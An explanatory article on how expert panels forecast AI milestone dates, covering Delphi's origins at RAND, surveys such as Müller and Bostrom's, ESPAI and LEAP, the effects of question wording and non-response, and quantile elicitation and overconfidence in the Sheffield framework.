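# Expert probability distributions for AI milestone dates: quantile elicitation, Delphi rounds and pooling

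## What it means to forecast an AI milestone with a panel of experts

Forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability often rely on the judgment of people who work in the field. A research group describes an achievement, called a milestone, such as machines that can do every job at least as well as people can. It asks anywhere from a few dozen to a few thousand researchers when they expect the milestone, then combines their answers, which are usually probabilities attached to dates. The methods for collecting and combining these answers are older than AI surveys. The best known is Delphi, in which anonymous experts answer the same questions several times and see a summary of the group's answers and reasons between rounds.

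### Why a distribution and not a date

Two researchers may both predict that a milestone will arrive in 2040, even though one is nearly sure it will fall between 2035 and 2045 and the other thinks it could come in 2030 or not before 2100. A ministry deciding now whether to prepare for the milestone to arrive in 2030 should respond differently to these two opinions, but it can't tell them apart from the single date. "2040" is also ambiguous, since it could mean the most likely year or the year by which the milestone has even odds of arriving. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted under researchers' direction, advises planners to use AI forecasts to lay out scenarios and warns against optimising around a point estimate. To follow that advice, planners need early and late dates as well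 as a middle one.

A researcher's full opinion about when a milestone will arrive fits on a graph with years from 2026 to 2100 along the bottom and probability from 0 to 100% up the side. The opinion is a line, called the cumulative distribution, that rises from near zero. Its height above any year is the probability that the milestone has arrived by then, so the line can flatten out but never fall. Suppose it passes through 10% at 2030, 50% at 2040 and 90% at 2075. Those three dates are quantiles, and the 50% quantile is the median. A reader can use the line to find the year for a given probability or the probability for a given year. If the researcher sees a 5% chance that the milestone never arrives, the line levels off at 95%.

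This line is the researcher's prior, the probabilities held before further evidence comes in. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, turns it into a posterior. The simplest evidence is the passing of time. If 2030 ends without the milestone and the researcher has learned nothing else about AI, the 10% placed on the years up to then is ruled out, and the remaining 90% is rescaled to 100%. The probability of arrival by 2040 falls from 50% to (50 − 10)/(100 − 10), or about 44%. The even-odds date moves from 2040 to roughly 2044, if the line is straight between 2040 and 2075.

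### The order of the work

The organisers first word the question so that everyone forecasts the same event and it will be clear later whether it has happened. Then they choose the panel. In the elicitation step, each member states a few quantiles or probabilities, and the organisers fit a curve to them. In a Delphi study, the organisers then give the members feedback and let them revise their answers. Finally, the organisers use a formula to pool the individual curves into one.

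Many published forecasts stop after pooling, although three steps remain. The organisers should allow for shared errors, because forty researchers who trained in the same departments and read the same papers do not provide forty independent estimates. They can then treat the pooled curve as a prior and update it as evidence arrives. Finally, when enough dates have passed, they score the forecasts against what happened. A mistake at any step carries through to the later ones, so if half the panel misreads a question, no pooling formula can correct the result.

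### Delphi at RAND

Delphi comes from the RAND Corporation, a research organisation much of whose early work concerned defence. *How to train your oracle* (Dayé, 2018) traces the method to a group of logicians and mathematicians there who ran experiments in the early 1950s on how well groups of experts predict. Olaf Helmer and Norman Dalkey asked four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer how many Hiroshima-type atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*.

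A decade later, *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) described a series of detailed questionnaires with controlled feedback of opinion between them. Khodyakov (2023) lists it as the first journal article on Delphi. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) gives the method three basic features: the group sees opinions without names; feedback between rounds is controlled, usually as a statistical summary; and a statistic such as the median represents the group's opinion.

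Helmer soon applied the method to the dates of future technology. For *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), Gordon and Helmer invited about 150 people, of whom 82 answered at least one questionnaire, including 42 RAND staff or consultants. The respondents formed six panels, on subjects from population growth to weapon systems, and each panel went through four questionnaires about two months apart. In the second questionnaire, the science panel divided its probability for each possible breakthrough among a set of time intervals, from which Gordon and Helmer calculated the year of even odds. Later questionnaires asked directly for two quantiles, the years by which the probability would reach 50% and 90%.

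One of the events was an AI milestone. The automation panel forecast when a machine would be available that comprehends standard IQ tests and scores above 150. In the third questionnaire, the median even-odds year was 1995, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1985 to 2025. In the fourth, the median was 1990 and the middle half ran from 1984 to 2000. An earlier version of the question had asked about machines as the most significant source of intelligence on earth, and the answers had extended to "never". Gordon and Helmer presented the case as an example of the effect of sharper wording. They also added a definition of "comprehends" before the last round, so it is impossible to say how much of the narrowing came from feedback and how much from the new wording. Although the panel came closer to agreement, no such machine was available by 2000, the year by which three quarters of its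 members had given it at least even odds.

The study's range from 1984 to 2000 measures disagreement between panelists, while the gap between one panelist's 50% year and 90% year measures that person's own uncertainty. Readers of expert forecasts easily confuse the two, but a panel can agree closely on the 50% year while every member remains very unsure of it. Across events that the panels expected by 2000, Gordon and Helmer found that the 90% date was typically 1.8 times as far in the future as the 50% date, so an event with a 50% chance of happening within 20 years had a 90% chance of happening within 36.

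### The first polls on human-level AI

Early polls about human-level AI did not use Delphi rounds or ask for probabilities. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked computer scientists how many years would pass before "computing exhibiting intelligence at adult human level". He described his respondents as 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, while *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) describes them as participants in a lecture series at University College London. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reproduces the five points on Michie's graph: 0 for five years, 1 for ten, 17 for twenty, 19 for fifty and 25 for more than fifty. It prints these as percentages, but they add up to 62, so they look more like counts of the 67 respondents. On that reading, about 70% of those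 who answered chose fifty years or more. Each person gave a single answer, so the poll shows how much the computer scientists disagreed but not how sure each of them was.

The next polls in Müller and Bostrom's account came more than thirty years later. At a 2006 Dartmouth College conference marking 50 years since the field's founding workshop there, the audience voted on when machines would first be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 votes, 41% were for "more than 50 years" and 41% were for "never".

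Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel then surveyed 21 participants in the 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad ability at a human level. The paper survey was not anonymous, and 18 of the 21 later answered follow-up questions by email. This time the organisers asked about probability. The 50% dates were 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam, 2040 for passing the Turing test (conversation that a judge cannot tell from a person's) and 2045 for research worthy of a Nobel Prize. The respondents were a small group who had chosen to attend a conference on building such systems. In 2011 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked 35 people at another specialist meeting for 10%, 50% and 90% dates for human-level machine intelligence, and the median 50% date was 2050.

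### Müller and Bostrom's survey

Vincent Müller and Bostrom put nearly the same question to a larger and more mixed group in 2012 and 2013. To avoid terms that belonged to one camp, such as "artificial general intelligence", they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) and defined it as a machine that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They later thought they should have said what "most" meant. Respondents first ticked the research approaches they thought would contribute to HLMI, partly to make them think about what it involves before naming a date. Then, assuming that science would continue without major disruption, they gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% probability that HLMI would exist. They could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never".

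| Group | Replies | Median 10% date | Median 50% date | Median 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Two AGI conferences, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| The 100 most-cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

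People remember the result in the bottom row, but its middle figure depends heavily on who replied. Three of the four groups put even odds at 2048 or 2050. The AGI conference-goers said 2040, and because they supplied 72 of the 170 replies, the overall median is also 2040. With the same replies, a plain average of the four group medians would be 2047, seven years later.

The choice of statistic matters even more. The mean of the 50% dates is 2081, four decades after the median, because respondents could answer no earlier than 2012 but as late as 5000. Respondents could also tick "never". Only 2 did so for the 10% date, but 28 (16.5%) did for the 90% date. Müller and Bostrom left those answers out of their averages, so the 90% dates probably look earlier than the whole group's opinion was. Even so, the 90% date is more than twice as far from 2012 as the 50% date, a wider gap than the RAND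 panels had typically left.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that Müller and Bostrom collected answers as probability distributions but analysed them only with descriptive statistics. The three headline dates, 2022, 2040 and 2075, are separate medians, so a curve drawn through them may not match any one respondent's opinion. The absence of HLMI by 2022 is only weak evidence against the forecast, because the typical respondent gave that outcome a 90% probability.

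Some of the people invited objected to the survey itself. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI research, wrote back, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." If sceptics stay away, the remaining experts' dates will be too early. Müller and Bostrom tested for this bias by pressing 28 people from the philosophy conference and most-cited author groups who had not replied. Of the three who then responded, the two from the most-cited group expected HLMI earlier than their group's median, and the conference participant expected it later than the conference group's median. Müller and Bostrom acknowledge that three replies are too few to settle whether non-response biased the results. They say they aimed to "gauge the perception" of the field, and they did not claim to make well-founded predictions.

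### Surveys, repeated panels and Delphi

Müller and Bostrom sent each person one questionnaire, and nobody saw anyone else's answers before replying. That is a one-off survey. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, has the same design on a larger scale. It has had four editions, but each edition draws its own sample of researchers. Sarma and colleagues report that the median 50% date for HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 edition to 2047 in the 2023 edition. Some of that shift may come from researchers who changed their minds, and some from a change in who answered. (ESPAI kept the name HLMI for a harder target, unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, so its dates do not compare directly with Müller and Bostrom's.)

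A repeated panel removes that doubt by surveying the same people each time. The Forecasting Research Institute has run one, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), since 2025. Its membership is largely constant, so the organisers can track each expert's answers and see whether a shift in the median comes from a few large revisions or many small ones.

In a Delphi, experts answer a question, see the group's answers and reasons, and then answer the same question again. The second round lets them reconsider in light of what their colleagues know. Surveying the same people repeatedly without this exchange, even for ten years, is not a Delphi, and mostly records how opinion changes as the world changes. Gordon and Helmer thought that a Delphi round need take no more than a month.

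The best-known dates for AI milestones come from one-off surveys and repeated panels. Respondents to a one-off survey cannot learn facts from colleagues or find out that they have misread the question. But they also avoid what Gordon and Helmer called "the milder form of anonymous social pressure", which is the influence of seeing a summary of other people's answers, even without names.

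## Defining the milestone and choosing the panel

ESPAI shows how much the wording of a milestone can matter. The survey describes nearly the same achievement in two ways and gives each description to a different random subset of its respondents. In the 2023 edition, respondents gave a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by 2047 under one description and by 2116 under the other.

### Every task or every occupation

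The earlier date is for HLMI, which in ESPAI's strict sense requires machines to beat human workers at every task. The later date is for full automation of labor (FAOL). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) defines FAOL as the point when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and both concern the machines' feasibility, not their adoption.

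| Edition | Respondents | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The respondent numbers come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Only some of the respondents answered each question (1,714 for HLMI and 774 for FAOL in 2023). AI Impacts collected the 2024 answers that December but did not publish them until September 2026. The dates for the 2024 edition come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio.hu.

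In every edition, respondents have put FAOL at least 56 years later than HLMI, even though the two definitions should produce similar dates. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation, and FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. Different people answered the two questions, so the gap could arise without any individual contradicting themselves.

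Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but they point to two differences in the surrounding questions. Only the HLMI respondents were told to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption", and only the FAOL respondents first answered a series of questions about particular occupations.

The instruction probably explains little of the gap. In AI Impacts' reanalysis of the 2023 answers, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, the curves fitted by the original method reach 20%, 50% and 80% in 2031, 2047 and 2110 for HLMI, and in 2051, 2110 and 2843 for FAOL. If the two groups differed only because the FAOL group allowed for wars and other disasters, that group would have to see about a 60% chance that a disaster had blocked the technology by 2051, when the probabilities are a little over 50% for HLMI and 20% for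 FAOL. In 2110 the probabilities are 80% and 50%, which imply a chance of just under 40%. Few researchers are likely to believe both that a disaster will probably have blocked the technology by mid-century and that AI research will then partly recover.

The preceding questions are a more plausible cause. FAOL respondents first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then thought of an occupation likely to be among the last that machines could take over, and estimated a year for that too. They therefore reached the FAOL question with a late year in mind for a hard case, and full automation could not come before that year. HLMI respondents did not answer such questions first. To test this explanation, the organisers could ask some respondents the FAOL question without the preceding ones.

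Respondents to the same survey also estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they began working in it. Grace and colleagues projected those rates forward and got a median of 19 more years, which is closer to the 24 for HLMI than to the 93 for FAOL. But the projection ignores acceleration and covers one area at a time, so it does not establish when machines will do everything.

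AI Impacts' reanalysis combines the answers to the two questions, treating them as measurements of the same opinion. The resulting 50% date is 2073. The reanalysis also changed how the curves were fitted and pooled, so the wording of the questions does not explain the whole move from 2047. It also presents evidence that the press and other writers have reported the HLMI result far more widely than the FAOL result, so many readers have seen only the earlier of the two dates.

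Some changes of wording seem to matter very little. In late 2019, a separate team surveyed machine learning researchers for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), asking when machines would be able to do "every or almost every task" that humans can do. "Almost every" is an easier target than "every", but the 50% date was 2060, close to ESPAI's 2061 in 2016 and 2060 in 2022. Respondents may react more to the picture a question brings to mind than to its exact wording.

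### Reading a change between editions

Two 50% dates for HLMI have been reported from the 2022 edition. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, a summary published soon after the survey, gives 2059, while Grace and colleagues later gave 2060. Both describe the date as 37 years away, so the difference is probably due to rounding. The survey ran from June to August 2022, and 37 years from then is mid-2059, so a shift of a few months can change the reported year. Neither source explains the discrepancy, but nothing suggests that the researchers' beliefs changed.

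Comparisons of survey editions can also confuse the expected date with the number of years until it. AI Impacts wrote in 2022 that the HLMI timeline had become about eight years shorter since 2016, but six of those years had passed, and the expected date had moved by only one or two. Portfolio.hu similarly reports that the horizon shrank from 45 years in 2016 to 18 in 2024. Eight of those 27 years had passed, and the other 19 reflect a change of opinion, nearly all of it after 2022.

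The FAOL date has moved more erratically. It moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in a single year. Its curve is so flat that small changes in probability move the date a long way. In the 2023 data, the curve takes 59 years to climb from 20% to 50%, compared with 16 years for HLMI, so a change of five percentage points would move the FAOL date by about ten years and the HLMI date by less than three. Individual answers are just as spread out. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports median answers from the 2016 edition of 50 years for a 10% chance of full automation, 100 years for 50% and 200 years for 90%.

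### Conditions and "never"

Because of the instruction about disruption, ESPAI's HLMI dates are conditional forecasts. A researcher might give HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 assuming no disruption, but also see a 20% chance of a disruption that would prevent it. The overall chance is then only 40%, so omitting the condition makes the forecast sound more confident than it was. The wording is also open to interpretation, since a treaty that halted AI research would disrupt science, but its supporters would not consider the disruption negative.

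A respondent who doubts that a milestone will ever arrive can't truthfully answer "by what year will the probability reach 90%?" unless the form includes a "never" option, as Müller and Bostrom's did. The organisers of LEAP instead asked separately whether the milestone will arrive before 2100 and when it will arrive if it does.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, measured by 2025 performance, in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. To give the question a definite outcome, the LEAP panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, asked panelists to forecast whether more than half of the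 panel will agree that such a system exists.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that the milestone will arrive before 2100. Assuming that it does, the experts' forecast reached 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. On these figures, the overall probability by 2050 is 80% of 50%, or 40%. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" is therefore a misleading summary, because it omits the 20% chance that the milestone does not arrive this century. The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 50/80, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the 50% and 75% points. If the curve is straight between 2050 and 2065, that happens in about 2057.

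That calculation treats the panel as one person. The 80% is a median across experts, and the expert who gives the median probability that AGI will arrive may not give the median answer about when. For example, three hypothetical panelists might put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 100%, 80% and 50%, and the chance that it arrives by 2050, if it arrives at all, at 50%, 90% and 20%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But multiplying each panelist's own two answers gives overall probabilities for 2050 of 50%, 72% and 10%, and their median is 50%. Anyone with the individual answers should combine each person's two answers before taking the median. Without them, 2057 is a rough estimate.

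LEAP's definition of AGI is easier to meet than HLMI in some ways, because it excludes physical work and a system can fail a tenth of tasks and cost more than people. Yet the conditional date is 2050, eight years later than ESPAI's latest date for HLMI. Some of LEAP's other requirements are stricter, since the system must be on sale, match a high standard of professional work and convince most of the panel. The two surveys also asked different experts, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from the definition. A footnote to the Forecasting Research Institute's post confusingly describes AGI as a system that beats "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, a standard that a system could miss even if it met the 90th-percentile one.

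### The dispute over LEAP's scenario question

An earlier LEAP question caused more trouble. In the panel's first survey, in 2025, members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. They then forecast the percentage of LEAP panelists who would say, at that date, that each description best matched what had happened. The average forecast for "rapid" was 23%, which the institute announced as a 23% chance of a world in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and develops new cures for cancer.

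A November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, raised several objections. One was that even the slow scenario was ambitious, with AI completing about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots loading dishwashers in some homes. A panelist who expected much less could only choose "slow", and the post's author suspected that such an ambitious lower end would pull everyone's expectations upward. Another was that the best match of three descriptions might still be a poor match, so a vote for "rapid" would not mean that everything in the description had come true.

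The author later added the objection that led to a correction, that a share of votes is not a probability. A forecaster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. To apply this to LEAP, suppose a panelist sees a 70% chance that progress is ordinary and 10% of the panel chooses "rapid", and a 30% chance that progress is fast and 60% of the panel chooses it. The probability that "rapid" wins the vote is then 30%, but the panelist might also think it reasonable to answer with the average share it can expect, 25%, or its most likely share, 10%.

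A co-author of the LEAP report replied in the discussion, adding that forum posts by people at the institute are not official positions. The co-author agreed that the results needed the words "best matching", but defended presenting them as probabilities on the grounds that a group of judges can later decide how a question resolves. This method, called intersubjective resolution, lets the institute reward accuracy even where there is no objective measurement. The co-author also argued that the panelists could understand the three-way choice, that a fuller set of scenarios would make the survey longer and the answers worse, and that other LEAP questions covered more extreme outcomes, and noted that some people thought AI had already reached the slow scenario.

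The defence works if all the panelists will vote the same way. The share for "rapid" will then be either 0 or 100%, and the average of those outcomes, weighted by their chances, equals the probability of "rapid". But panelists who disagree about present-day AI are unlikely to be unanimous in 2030. Even if they were, a panelist who thought "rapid" had a 30% chance might enter the most likely share, zero, rather than the average, 30%.

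By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed the report to state that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panelists will say that AI most closely matches the rapid scenario. This corrected the description of the answers but did not resolve the concern about the scenarios themselves. Giving a second group a slow scenario in which AI barely improves, and comparing the two groups' answers, would show how much the choice of scenarios matters. The critic cited ESPAI's gap between tasks and occupations as a reason to take such effects seriously. The LEAP author replied that people can reasonably dispute whether tasks and occupations mean the same thing.

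The 2026 AGI question also depends on a future vote of the panel, but it avoids the arithmetic problem because its outcome is yes or no. Panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel will agree.

### Who counts as an expert

ESPAI's sampling frame, the list from which its organisers draw invitations, consists of published authors. For the 2023 edition, they wrote to everyone whose contact details they could find among the previous year's authors at six leading venues for AI research, five conferences and one journal. Selecting by publication keeps the organisers' opinions out of the choice and lets others check the list. It also includes a doctoral student who helped with one paper on image compression while excluding an economist who has studied automation for decades. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents, though experts in AI research, may lack forecasting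 skill or knowledge of the non-technical forces that affect AI.

A real change of opinion explains the 13-year move in the HLMI date better than the change in invitees does. The 2022 survey drew on only two of the six venues used in 2023, but the 2023 respondents from the four added venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. *Forecasting AI Progress* likewise found, in a 2019 survey, that newly contacted researchers held similar views to the people who had answered ESPAI in 2016.

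According to Portfolio.hu, the ESPAI organisers think the 2024 edition probably gives too little weight to researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems, because those companies now publish less at the six venues. Their staff may well expect faster progress. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. This is only weak evidence about ESPAI, because the comparison group was the general public rather than academic researchers. Company staff include some of the best-informed people, since they see systems before release, but they have also chosen to work on those systems and may profit if they succeed.

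Still, adding these researchers could have only a limited effect on ESPAI's average. If they should have made up a tenth of the sample, none of them answered, and all were certain that HLMI would arrive by 2047, including them would raise the 2023 survey's average probability for that year from 50% to 55%. The greater loss may be their knowledge of unreleased systems, though the other respondents would not learn of it in a one-off survey anyway.

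### Who answers

Most invited researchers do not reply. The 2023 edition had a response rate of 15%. For the 2024 edition, according to Portfolio.hu, the organisers sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, or 10%. They removed people they had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 for analysis.

Soon after the 2023 results appeared, a commenter on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) objected that researchers who are unconcerned about AI might not have opened the survey, and that their answers would have differed. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods responds to this and similar criticisms. It compares the survey's 15% response rate with those in Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, where the median was 26% but the expected rate for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations was around 10%. A similar survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues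 in 2025 had a 4% response rate.

AI Impacts also took steps to attract people with no special interest in AI risk. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and the organisers sent reminders and paid about 2,000 respondents $50 each. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. Of those who answered at least one, 95% reached the end, so few people left when questions about human extinction appeared. Only 10.3% of respondents reported a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought little or very little about the subject gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or a similar catastrophe, the same as the whole sample.

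These are good answers to the charge that worried researchers produced the extinction figure, but they bear less directly on the milestone dates, since a researcher could expect HLMI soon, or not for centuries, without being worried about it. The best evidence on whether non-response skewed the dates comes from comparing groups that replied at different rates. People who took their first degree in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI earlier, so correcting for their underrepresentation would make the pooled date earlier. Women replied at about 66% of the average rate, but they were only about a tenth of those invited, so their lower response rate could not change the results much.

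These comparisons detect bias only when it follows a characteristic that the organisers can look up. They cannot show whether, among people of the same sex, country and type of job, sceptics ignored the email more often than enthusiasts did. If 15% of invitees answered and their average probability for 2047 was 50%, the average for all invitees could lie anywhere from 7.5%, if everyone else would have answered zero, to 92.5%, if everyone else was certain. Neither extreme is credible, but applying the result to the whole field requires assuming that the people who didn't reply think much like those who did. The lower the response rate, the more the estimate depends on this assumption.

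The removals in 2024 amount to 23% of the responses, and AI Impacts had itself criticized O'Donovan and colleagues for excluding about 20% of completed surveys. Removing people who should never have been invited is sound practice. But because they sent nearly a quarter of the replies, the list of 19,874 addresses probably contained many more of them, and the true response rate among eligible researchers is uncertain.

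### A large sample or a small, varied panel

A larger sample reduces random sampling error. If individual probabilities for some year typically differ from the average by 30 percentage points, the standard error of the average is about 0.7 points with 1,714 random respondents and 6 points with 25. But a larger sample does not reduce bias in the sampling frame, the replies or the question. Around 2051, the choice between "tasks" and "occupations" alone changes the probability in ESPAI's results by 30 points, five times the standard error of the 25-person sample. Grace and colleagues caution that the confidence interval in their 2023 results is narrower because there were more respondents, not because researchers had come closer to agreement.

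With a small panel, organisers can choose people for what they know. LEAP's members include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate forecasts). Such a panel can include company researchers who no longer publish and people who understand the costs of running AI systems, which matter if the milestone's definition includes the price of the work. Members with different training are also less likely to share the same mistakes, so each adds more information.

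However, the organisers' choice of members can decide the result. In a 2025 LEAP survey described by Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30%. An organiser with contacts mainly in one of these groups could report a confident consensus that the wider field does not share. Publishing the selection criteria and reporting the groups separately both help. When LEAP reported experts and superforecasters separately, their conditional AGI dates were close, at 2050 and 2047 respectively.

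A large sample from a public list is better for estimating what AI researchers in general believe, provided that enough of those sampled reply. Organisers of a Delphi study instead look for people who know different things, and they keep the panel small enough for everyone to read what the others write.

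## Asking for quantiles and fitting a curve

ESPAI asks each respondent to enter three numbers about a milestone in a web form. To produce a forecast for a health ministry or a food safety agency, an interviewer may spend a whole day with five experts. Both methods fit a curve to a few numbers, but the interview gives experts more chances to notice that their numbers do not match their beliefs.

### An elicitation interview

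Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a set of templates, slides and software for such interviews. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), O'Hagan describes a workshop he ran in 2014 for a UK project on demand for health services in 2035. Five experts, including a statistician and an epidemiologist, forecast how many long-term conditions, such as diabetes and heart disease, people aged 85 and over would have.

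The experts began by reading a dossier of evidence, which the organisers had sent them in draft so that they could add to it. The dossier is meant to counteract people's tendency to rely on whatever evidence comes to mind most easily, usually recent findings and their own work. On an AI panel, it might keep experts from focusing on last month's model release and overlooking older evidence. The experts also practised on another quantity before starting the first real question at 14:15. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried to collect probability distributions in a Delphi, it emailed its experts detailed instructions instead of training them, and their answers showed that they had either not read or not understood the instructions. AI researchers answering a web survey could make the same mistakes.

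If the interview were about the date of an AI milestone, each expert would first privately write down the earliest and latest plausible dates, chosen so that any date outside that range would be very surprising. The facilitator would then ask the expert to imagine a report that the milestone had arrived just outside the range. If the expert would believe the report, the range is too narrow. Finally, the facilitator would tell the group the earliest and latest dates given by any expert, and each expert could widen their own range.

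Next the expert gives the median, splits the period before it into two equally likely parts, and does the same with the period after it. The dates that divide these periods are the quartiles, where the expert's cumulative probability reaches 25% and 75%.

O'Hagan chose this order because of anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. He tested for anchoring with about 180 people who attended his courses. They estimated the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 2 million Muslims in England and Wales, and the probability that it had counted more than 8 million. Those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher average probabilities for both. In a SHELF interview, experts see only their own numbers, one on each side of the median, so the anchoring effects should roughly cancel.

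The facilitator then challenges the answers. If an expert's lower quartile, median and upper quartile are 11, 20 and 34 years from now, the expert should be equally willing to bet on the next 11 years, the 9 after that, the 14 after that, and all later dates together. An expert who prefers one of these bets needs to move a date. Finally, the facilitator fits a curve and shows it to the expert, who can object to implications that nobody asked about, such as a 1% chance that the milestone arrives within a year. ESPAI's respondents had no such chance because, as AI Impacts points out, they typed numbers into text boxes and never saw the curves that the analysts later fitted.

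### Quartiles, tertiles and four-step questions

SHELF also lets experts give tertiles, the two dates that divide the future into three equally likely parts, instead of quartiles. In its third method, roulette, experts spread counters over about ten periods according to how likely each one is. Experts find roulette easy, but O'Hagan recommends against it because people tend to spread probability too evenly over the categories they see. When he asked course participants how many medals China would win at the next Summer Olympics, those who saw a single category for "less than 60" gave it 7.7% on average, while those who saw that range split into two categories gave them 10.4% in total. The sample was small, but the result matches earlier experiments. Gordon and Helmer's science panel, which divided its probabilities among time intervals in 1964, may have had the same problem. The UK government's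 guide *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* covers four methods, including tertile and roulette.

*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested a different format, with four questions. The expert gives a realistic lowest value, a realistic highest value and a best guess, and then says how likely the truth is to fall between the lowest and the highest. In the older three-point version, the organisers set the confidence level, for example at 80%, and the expert gives an interval to match.

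The table below shows how a perfectly consistent researcher would answer each kind of question. This researcher gives the milestone a 10% chance of arriving within 5 years, about 50% within 20 and 90% within 50.

| Method | What the expert gives | Consistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| SHELF quartiles | Plausible range; median; quartiles | 1 to 100 years; 20 years; 11 and 34 years |
| SHELF tertiles | Plausible range; median; tertiles | 1 to 100 years; 20 years; 14 and 29 years |
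| Four-step | Lowest; highest; best guess; confidence | 5 years; 50 years; 20 years; 80% |
| ESPAI, fixed probabilities | Years for 10%, 50% and 90% | 5, 20 and 50 years |
| ESPAI, fixed years | Probabilities at 10, 20 and 40 years | 23%, 49% and 82% |

The SHELF questions are about the middle of the distribution. Experts only have to judge whether periods are equally likely, but the organisers learn little about early and late dates, which a planner may care about most. The four-step questions cover earlier and later dates, but experts choose different confidence levels, so the organisers have to convert the intervals before comparing them. The usual method stretches each side of the interval in proportion to the change in confidence. If an expert gives a best estimate of 20 years and is 60% confident in a range of 8 to 40, the 80% interval is a third wider on each side and runs from 4 to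 about 47 years.

Dates need more care, because an unreached milestone cannot arrive in the past. If an expert is 50% confident that a milestone is 5 to 40 years away, with a best guess of 20, the same method produces an 80% interval that starts four years ago. Stretching the ratio of each bound to the best guess, instead of the difference between them, gives an interval of about 2 to 61 years.

### Why intervals come out too narrow

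Psychologists test how well people judge their own uncertainty by asking them for intervals around quantities that can be checked, then measuring the hit rate, which is the proportion of intervals that contain the true value. The hit rate for 90% intervals should be 90%, but Haran, in a doctoral dissertation at Carnegie Mellon University, puts the typical figure at about 50%. O'Hagan mentions studies in which 95% intervals had hit rates as low as 65%. Expertise does not necessarily help. In one comparison, IT professionals gave intervals that were centred closer to the truth than university students' intervals but were also narrower. These two effects cancelled out, so both groups were about equally overconfident.

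Overconfidence depends partly on how organisers ask the question. Soll and Klayman (2004) asked some people for a single 80% interval and others for its two ends separately, as a number the truth had a 90% chance of exceeding and a number it had a 90% chance of falling below. People who gave the ends separately were less overconfident, though Hu and Simmons (2023) call the improvement slight. Soll and Klayman suggest that two questions make people search their knowledge twice. They also found that some intervals were only 40% as wide as they needed to be. ESPAI's fixed-probability form already asks for the 10% and 90% dates separately, so it should get any benefit that comes from separate questions.

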